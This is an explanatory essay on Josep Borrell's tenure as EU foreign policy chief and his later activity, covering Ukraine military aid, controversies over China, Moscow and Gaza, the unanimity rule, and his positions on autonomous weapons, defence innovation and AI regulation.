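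The European Peace Facility made a more direct difference. The treaty bars the EU's budget from paying for military operations, so governments finance a separate fund, roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. Borrell's predecessor, Federica Mogherini, proposed it in 2018, and governments set it up in 2021. A country that sends weapons to Ukraine can claim back part of their value.

On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion, governments approved €500 million from the fund for Ukraine, including €450 million for lethal weapons. The EU had never before funded lethal arms for a country at war. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are neutral, used the formal abstention to stay out of the lethal aid. Governments later raised the fund's limit from €5.7 billion to more than €17 billion and set aside about €11 billion for Ukraine.

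These payments also required unanimity. From 2023 Hungary, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, blocked repayments that eventually came to more than €6 billion. Borrell avoided a Hungarian veto on a separate source of money, the profits on Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. Hungary had abstained when governments decided to set those profits aside, so he argued that it had no say over how to spend them. The first €1.5 billion became available in July 2024.

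In March 2023 governments also adopted his plan to send Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but they delivered little more than half by the deadline. In April 2024 he pointed out that Western armies had about 100 Patriot air defence batteries but could not find the seven Ukraine was asking for.

In November 2024, Borrell's *Europe in the 'Arc of Fire'*, a collection of his articles and speeches, put Europe's total support for Ukraine at €122 billion, including €45 billion in military aid. Most of the military aid came directly from national governments, so these totals don't measure what Borrell controlled. He admitted that the aid was too little to protect Ukraine's power stations or stop the Russian advance in Donetsk.

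### China, Moscow and the garden

In April 2020 the EEAS published a report on disinformation about the COVID-19 pandemic. The New York Times reported that officials had toned down its criticism of China after complaints from Beijing. Borrell told the European Parliament on 30 April that China had expressed concerns, but he denied giving in to pressure. He said there had been two reports, one for internal use and one for publication. That does not fully answer the charge, because the published text also differed from an earlier draft meant for the public. He then blamed the leak on staff and asked why members gave so much weight to one employee's opinion, which angered many of his officials.

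His trip to Moscow in February 2021 did him more damage. Russia had just jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and police were arresting thousands of protesters. Several governments had advised Borrell not to go. At their joint press conference, Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, called the EU an "unreliable partner". Russia expelled three European diplomats during the visit, and more than 70 members of the European Parliament called for Borrell's resignation.

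Borrell replied that he had gone to test whether Russia wanted better relations and to raise Navalny's case in person. He described the press conference as aggressively staged and concluded that Russia was moving away from Europe. In March the EU sanctioned four senior Russian officials over Navalny's imprisonment. There was a case for talking to Moscow, but Borrell could have drawn much the same conclusion without giving Lavrov a public platform. He also can't blame the unanimity rule, since the treaty let him conduct such talks without a vote and he chose to go.

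On 13 October 2022 he opened a new European diplomatic academy in Bruges and told the students that Europe was a garden and that most of the rest of the world was a jungle that could invade it. The United Arab Emirates summoned the acting head of the EU's mission and called the remarks "inappropriate and discriminatory".

Borrell apologised to anyone he had offended but rejected the accusation of colonial thinking. He said that by "jungle" he had meant a world in which the strong ignore the law. The speech partly supports him, because he had argued against building walls and told Europe's "gardeners" to go out and engage with other countries. But he had also divided the world into Europe and nearly everyone else. The image was a bad choice for a diplomat trying to win support for Ukraine in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

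### Gaza

Before the Gaza war, Borrell had tried to revive European diplomacy in the Middle East. In 2022 he convened the council that oversees EU-Israel relations, for the first time in about a decade. In September 2023 he, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the Arab League brought together more than 60 countries in support of a Palestinian state alongside Israel.

Borrell condemned Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 as barbaric and terrorist. Three days later he said Israel's blockade of Gaza broke international law. In March 2024 he called depriving Palestinians of food a serious violation of humanitarian law. In May he demanded that Israel halt its assault on Rafah and that Hamas release all its hostages. Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, confronted him over his months of criticism of Israel and told him that he did not speak for Germany.

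Scholz was right that a High Representative can't create a common position by announcing one. Member states split three ways in UN votes on Gaza, so Borrell's strongest statements went beyond what they had all agreed. But his job also included defending international law, even when one government disliked the result. In the April 2024 speech, Borrell argued that if the EU calls something a war crime in one place, it "is a war crime everywhere". He feared that countries outside Europe would otherwise see the EU's support for Ukraine as hypocrisy.

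He had little success turning this view into policy. In August 2024 he asked ministers to consider sanctions on members of the Israeli government, and in November he proposed suspending the EU's political dialogue with Israel. Neither proposal won the unanimous support it needed. The EU was Israel's largest trading partner and the largest donor to the Palestinians, so it had ways to put pressure on both sides. Borrell admitted that the EU had "essentially given up" using them because it was divided, and that it had made no real difference.

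### His own account and other people's

At the end of his term Borrell compared the results with what he had told the European Parliament in 2019.

| What he said in 2019 | His verdict in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The EU should combine national foreign policies with the Commission's powers | Only partly achieved |
| Trade and other economic tools should serve a strategy | Among the areas of most progress, with tighter controls on foreign investment and sensitive exports |
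| Member states should spend on defence together | They bought 18 per cent of their equipment jointly, against a target of 35 per cent |
| Africa needs a broad partnership that goes beyond migration | The pandemic, conflicts and Russian influence prevented most of it |
| European defence should strengthen NATO | The old quarrel over whether it would weaken NATO had disappeared |

This is unusually frank for an outgoing official, but the successes he cites include joint vaccine purchases and €750 billion of common borrowing during the pandemic, which owed more to national leaders and the Commission than to him. One of his main statistics is also unreliable. The essay puts the share of additional military equipment bought outside the EU since 2022 at 45 per cent, while the book, from the same autumn, puts it at almost 80 per cent. Both figures support his argument that Europe depends on foreign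 suppliers, but they suggest very different levels of dependence.

Borrell blamed the failures mainly on the unanimity rule, which he said had delayed decisions on Belarus, Ukraine and the Middle East by weeks and sometimes months. Outside researchers largely agree. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (2023) found that the rule had obstructed action on human rights, sanctions and missions abroad. Two law professors, Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno, argue in Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) that the problem has outlasted both Borrell and Orbán. Slovakia has partly taken over Hungary's role on Russia, and Germany has blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians.

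Goldmann and Alemanno argue that unanimity benefits large countries more than small ones, though its defenders usually say it protects small countries. They reason that a small country that needs goodwill on other matters can't use its veto often. Orbán was an exception because he had stopped caring about his standing.

There is less agreement about a solution. Borrell suggested requiring a very large majority, or unanimity minus one or two countries. That would probably need a new treaty, which Goldmann and Alemanno consider politically unthinkable for now. They prefer the existing rules, which let national leaders agree unanimously to have ministers decide more questions by qualified majority. This method excludes military decisions, so it would not have ended Hungary's veto over the Peace Facility. The EU can also base some measures on trade law, where majority voting already applies,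 as it did when it decided to phase out Russian fossil fuels.

The voting rule explains much of what Borrell failed to achieve on Belarus and Gaza, but the visit to Moscow, the "garden" speech and his treatment of his staff in 2020 were his own mistakes.

### After Brussels

Kaja Kallas, a former prime minister of Estonia, succeeded Borrell on 1 December 2024. Two weeks later the board of CIDOB, a research centre on international affairs in Barcelona, proposed him as its next president, saying it wanted to strengthen its international position. He replaced the historian Antoni Segura. At his first appearance as president, on 5 April 2025, he asked people not to forget Gaza, according to Ara's *Borrell demands that Gaza not be forgotten in his debut as president* (2025). He also joined the council of the Mo Ibrahim Foundation, which promotes good government in Africa, and the advisory board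 of the Spanish media company Prisa.

After leaving office, Borrell no longer had to speak for 27 governments. In May 2025 he accused Israel of committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies.

His view of the United States changed more. In 2024 he called NATO "absolutely irreplaceable", although he warned that American protection might not last. After the US strikes on Venezuela in January 2026, he accused Donald Trump of clearly violating international law and called for Europe to become more independent. In the interview *Josep Borrell* (Gómez Cotta, 2026), he said that Trump aimed to end liberal democracy in the United States. By August he was saying that Europe had more enemies or adversaries than friends and allies. Europa Press' *Borrell asegura que Europa se ha encontrado "de repente" con un mundo* (2026) reported that he saw military pressure from Russia, commercial pressure from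 China and ideological pressure from the United States. He thought the United States might now be a threat, or at least might not help in difficult times. He wanted the EU to become more than an economic and monetary union.

He still criticises Europe's response to migration. When thousands of Moroccans reached Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, in the summer of 2026, he said most EU governments had panicked. Público's *Borrell califica de "histérica y absurda" la respuesta de la Unión Europea* (2026) reported that he called the EU's response hysterical and absurd. He sees immigration as part of the answer to Europe's ageing population.

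He has also kept up his long-standing interest in Latin America. As High Representative he pushed for a trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and negotiators concluded it on 6 December 2024, five days after he left office. At a Prisa forum in Barcelona on 2 November 2026, he urged Latin American countries to integrate by starting with lithium, electricity and agriculture, much as Europe had started with coal and steel. Europa Press' *Borrell ve "imperativo" que América Latina se integre a nivel interno* (2026) reported his complaint that only 9 per cent of the region's exports go to Europe. He said that admitting them all tariff-free would cause problems for some European industries but send a powerful political message.

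## What did he say and do about artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons?

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding. When Borrell spoke about them as High Representative, he presented a position that EU governments had agreed before he took office. He argued his own views on military technology more broadly, mostly in speeches and on his official blog. In the blog's introduction, *Uma janela para o mundo* (EEAS), he wrote that his duties did not always let him speak as clearly as he wished and that he would try to give his personal views on the blog. He also used it to report what ministers had decided, so not everything there is his own opinion.

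### The position he inherited

Federica Mogherini, his predecessor, explained the EU's position to the European Parliament in September 2018. The EEAS summed it up in four points in *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018):

- International law applies to all weapons.
- People must make the decisions about lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable for life and death.
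- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva, is the right place to discuss and regulate these weapons.
- Policy should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI.

The Parliament went further that same week. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament speaks out against "killer robots"* reported that an overwhelming majority called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without significant human control. Members asked the Commission and national governments to agree on a common position and defend a ban internationally.

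Mogherini and the Parliament agreed that people must stay in control, but the Parliament also wanted a new legal prohibition. The EEAS said only that regulation should define which aspects of the technology to prohibit, and the four points did not include a ban. The Parliament's resolutions do not bind governments on foreign policy, so Borrell took office with the four points as his brief.

An EU representative set out the EU's position on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2020, in the statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (EEAS, 2020). The EU asked states to determine what type and degree of human control is needed to comply with the laws of war. It also encouraged them to review the legality of every new weapon, and it supported 11 guiding principles that the expert group had adopted in 2019. One of these, proposed by Belgium and Ireland,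 allows the interaction between people and machines to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could therefore argue that its engineers exercise control when they design a weapon, and its officers when they limit where it may fly, even if nobody approves each strike. This flexibility makes it easier for states to agree on the principle but harder to tell which weapons violate it.

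### The parliamentary answer and the Defence Fund

Borrell answered *Parliamentary question* E-004779/2020 on behalf of the European Commission, so the text is poor evidence of his private opinion. He repeated that the Convention was the relevant forum because it combines diplomatic, legal and military expertise and includes international organisations and civil society. He did not mention its main weakness, which is that its members decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest, much as one government can under the EU's unanimity rule.

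He also warned against hampering research on "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Software that steers a delivery drone around trees can also steer an armed one, so a ban on the research would stop both. The EU's approach is to regulate the weapons and not the research, which only works if weapons undergo legal review before an army uses them.

Borrell's answer was most concrete about the European Defence Fund, the EU budget programme that finances joint defence research and development. The draft regulation he described bars the fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". It still allows funding for early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

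The last words of the exclusion narrow it considerably. A weapon that finds and destroys unmanned drones by itself does not strike people, so it falls outside the exclusion even without the exception for countermeasures. The wording leaves unclear whether attacking a crewed tank counts as striking people. The exception makes sense because a person may have no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile. But whether a system is defensive depends partly on how an army uses it. Software that recognises an approaching vehicle could help soldiers defend a base or carry out an ambush.

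Borrell's role was to report the rule, which also covers only EU money. The fund has about €8 billion for seven years, or roughly €1.1 billion a year. By Borrell's later figures, the EU and its member states together spend €14.4 billion a year on military research and development, so the fund accounts for about 8 per cent. National governments can finance other projects within international law. Even so, the exclusion sets a condition for receiving money from the fund, which the Parliament's 2018 resolution could not do.

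### Where the talks stand in 2026

The EU kept its position after Borrell left. In its 2025 submission to the UN, *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*, it again insisted that people must always keep judgement and control over the use of force. All member states have also endorsed non-binding international declarations on the responsible military use of AI.

In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution asked the Convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", which fell short of the immediate treaty talks that Stop Killer Robots wanted. In 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International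 Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called for binding rules. Common Dreams quoted their warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target people. The expert group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

The consensus did not last. At the Convention's review conference in November 2026, Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Delegates talked informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, with a report due in 2028. The decision does not mention a binding treaty. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the result as two years in which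 countries can suggest rules that may be binding or optional.

EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had, like Russia, resisted binding rules. EU governments also disagreed on the legal form. Stanciuc lists Ireland, Belgium and Austria among the countries that wanted rules, while France proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding parts and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Eight years after the Parliament's vote, EU members still share the principle of human control but have not agreed on how to make it law.

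### "Defence-irrelevant"

On 7 December 2021, Borrell told the annual conference of the European Defence Agency, which he headed, that Europe had to invest heavily in defence innovation or become "defence-irrelevant". Without that investment, he said, European countries would still have armies and hold parades, but they would not count in power politics. The National reported his view that AI could completely change the nature of warfare. He also said that terrorists were already using commercial drones.

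To support the warning, he said that EU defence ministries had spent €2.5 billion on research and technology in 2020, or 1.2 per cent of their defence budgets. Gessant, in *Josep Borrell calls on Member States to invest more in defence innovation*, quotes him as saying that the United States spent at least $14 billion a year. That was about five times the EU figure at the exchange rate of the time, although The National reports that he said seven times. He added that Google spent almost ten times as much as all the ministries together.

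The Google comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the company's whole research and development budget against public spending on "research and technology" alone. That narrower category covers early work on new ideas, but not the much larger cost of turning them into a finished aircraft or missile. Google also spends most of its money on things no army needs. Borrell's broader point is stronger, because armies increasingly adapt technology that companies first developed for civilian customers.

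Borrell proposed a defence innovation hub inside the European Defence Agency. Finabel's *Innovation in Europe Prospects for an EDA Defence Innovation Hub* (2022) quotes him as saying it would get new solutions "closer to the military user". The agency set up the hub, which helps armed forces identify gaps and specify what they need.

Borrell (2022), in *European Defence Agency*, announced that spending on defence research and technology had risen by 41 per cent in 2021, to €3.6 billion. He gave his warning near the end of that year, so it cannot explain the rise. He also mentioned AI among the fields covered by the Defence Fund's first 61 projects, which shared €1.2 billion. A year later Borrell (2023), in *Defence*, reported that research spending had fallen by almost 6 per cent in 2022, even as total defence spending grew. "We cannot spend more, invest more and research less," he told the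 agency's conference.

During the war in Ukraine, Borrell announced that he would propose a fund to help the country develop drones and AI, according to Odessa Journal's *The EU may create a fund for Ukraine*. He described small drones with a range of 20 kilometres and a two-kilogram explosive charge, which were cheap enough to use in large numbers and had forced tanks to hide and serve as static artillery. He thought the best defence against a swarm was to jam its communications. He also wanted Europe to support newer methods while continuing to send ordinary ammunition. He needed the member states to agree to the fund, and there is no evidence that they created it.

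### Technological sovereignty

Borrell developed the argument in his 2024 essay *Defence technologies* (EEAS), written after a conference in Las Palmas. He treated it as part of technological sovereignty, by which he meant Europe's ability to make critical technologies or obtain them securely, without depending on a few outside suppliers. He called for closer partnerships with trusted countries and did not want Europe to make everything itself.

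| What he compared | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and development, per year | €14.4 billion | €130 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | About €9 billion, including Britain | €62.5 billion |

The first gap is about nine to one, which Borrell rounded up to ten. He thought Europe also wasted much of its smaller sum because each country set its own priorities. The second gap is about seven to one, and it would be wider without Britain, which is outside the EU. Private investment is an imperfect measure of a country's strength in AI. Borrell's figure for China was €7.3 billion, less than Europe's, but it excludes Chinese state spending.

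In the essay, Borrell explained why civilian investment matters to armies. Radar, the internet and satellite navigation began as military projects and later spread to civilian use. Now armies often adopt civilian technology instead, because an advanced chip costs billions to develop and only a large commercial market can repay that. In Ukraine, Microsoft protected the government's digital infrastructure and Starlink, a commercial satellite network, kept the army connected. Borrell wrote that AI was already in use in autonomous weapons, cyber operations and surveillance. It helped drones in Ukraine avoid obstacles and identify possible targets, and it could combine data from many sensors to predict where an attack would come.

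His remedies were mainly financial. He wanted more public money, a single European capital market to direct savings towards technology, a larger role for the European Investment Bank in defence, and possibly joint EU borrowing. He acknowledged the objection that joint borrowing might pay for the armies of countries that had made little effort themselves.

In 2024 his example of a dangerous dependence was DJI, a Chinese company that controlled an estimated 70 per cent of the world's commercial drone production. By June 2026 he was more worried about the United States. Brussels Signal's *Borrell warns war is 'a possible reality' in Europe* reported that he urged the EU to rely less on American technology and energy and to develop its own capabilities, without turning to Russia or China. The change matches his broader loss of confidence in Washington after he left office.

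By then technological sovereignty had become EU policy. In January 2026 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026) by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions. In June the European Commission proposed a package on chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, which it outlined in *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026). Borrell had promoted technological sovereignty, but he wrote in 2024 that the idea had become fashionable, and he had no part in the package.

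### Faster weapons and human control

Borrell called in his own name for Europe to move faster on military AI, while the position he represented required people to control the use of force. There is a good case that the two are compatible, because much military AI does not decide whom to kill. It can map a battlefield, predict when a vehicle will break down or guide a robot that carries the wounded. The European Union told the UN that AI can help people make quicker and better decisions by sorting large amounts of data from drones and satellites. An officer with better information may have more control over the use of force. The Defence Fund's exclusion also shows that the EU can fund military technology while refusing to fund one kind of weapon.

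Borrell's 2021 speech suggests another argument for compatibility. He said whoever led in technology and set the standards would dominate the future, so if Europe fell behind, it would have to follow other countries' rules. Technological strength may be necessary for influence, but it does not make a country favour restraint. The United States was far ahead of Europe in military research but still asked for optional guidelines in Geneva.

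The first objection is speed. In the same reply to the UN, the EU accepted that AI shortens the time between observing something and acting on it, and that this makes human control harder to keep. It also feared that armies might misread one another and escalate by accident. If software proposes a target and an officer has three seconds to approve it, the officer formally makes the decision but hardly has time to judge it.

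Jamming, which Borrell himself discussed, creates a further difficulty. It makes a drone useless if the drone needs instructions from a pilot, but does much less to one that can recognise its target and finish the attack alone. So the better jamming works, the more reason each army has to remove the pilot from the last part of the flight. Swarms create similar pressure because one person can't examine dozens of targets at once.

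His two positions are compatible for most of the uses he described, but they conflict over weapons whose advantage comes from not waiting for a person. For those, Europe would have to accept either a slower weapon or looser control, and Borrell did not say which he would choose. In the 2024 essay, he noted that autonomous weapons already used AI and called for heavy investment in AI and drones, but he left out the hardest part of the problem by not mentioning human control. That omission doesn't show that he had abandoned the EU's position.

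### Regulation, disinformation and advanced AI

Borrell's fullest statement on regulating AI is a 2023 blog post, *Our stakes in digital diplomacy* (EEAS). He defended the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, then still under negotiation. He wrote that critics had once dismissed the idea of European rules as the work of bureaucrats who wanted to kill innovation, but that many people, even in Silicon Valley, were now waiting for the law. He mentioned both the "enormous" potential of systems such as ChatGPT and well-founded concerns about data and privacy.

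He also argued that Europe could not set rules for a technology it did not help to build. As evidence that it could compete, he cited two of the world's five fastest supercomputers, in Finland and Italy, and European makers of undersea cables and 5G equipment. He worried more that Russia, China and other states wanted governments alone to control the internet, which would turn it into a tool for controlling people. In the same post he reported that the ministers had agreed to take a more active part in writing international digital rules.

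He treated disinformation as a security threat. Borrell (2024), in *Schuman Security and Defence Forum*, listed information manipulation alongside cyberattacks and the use of migrants to put pressure on a border, but he did not connect it with AI. In his end-of-term essay, he counted the EU's measures to discipline the large social media platforms among its successes, but he did not discuss AI-generated propaganda.

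His only known reference to extreme risks from AI is in the 2023 blog post. He noted that "authoritative voices" in the technology industry were warning of "existential risks" and of people being "harmed or killed", and he concluded that AI had enormous strategic and security implications. He neither endorsed nor disputed the warnings. He is not known to have said, in office or since, whether people could lose control of advanced AI or what governments should do to prevent it.
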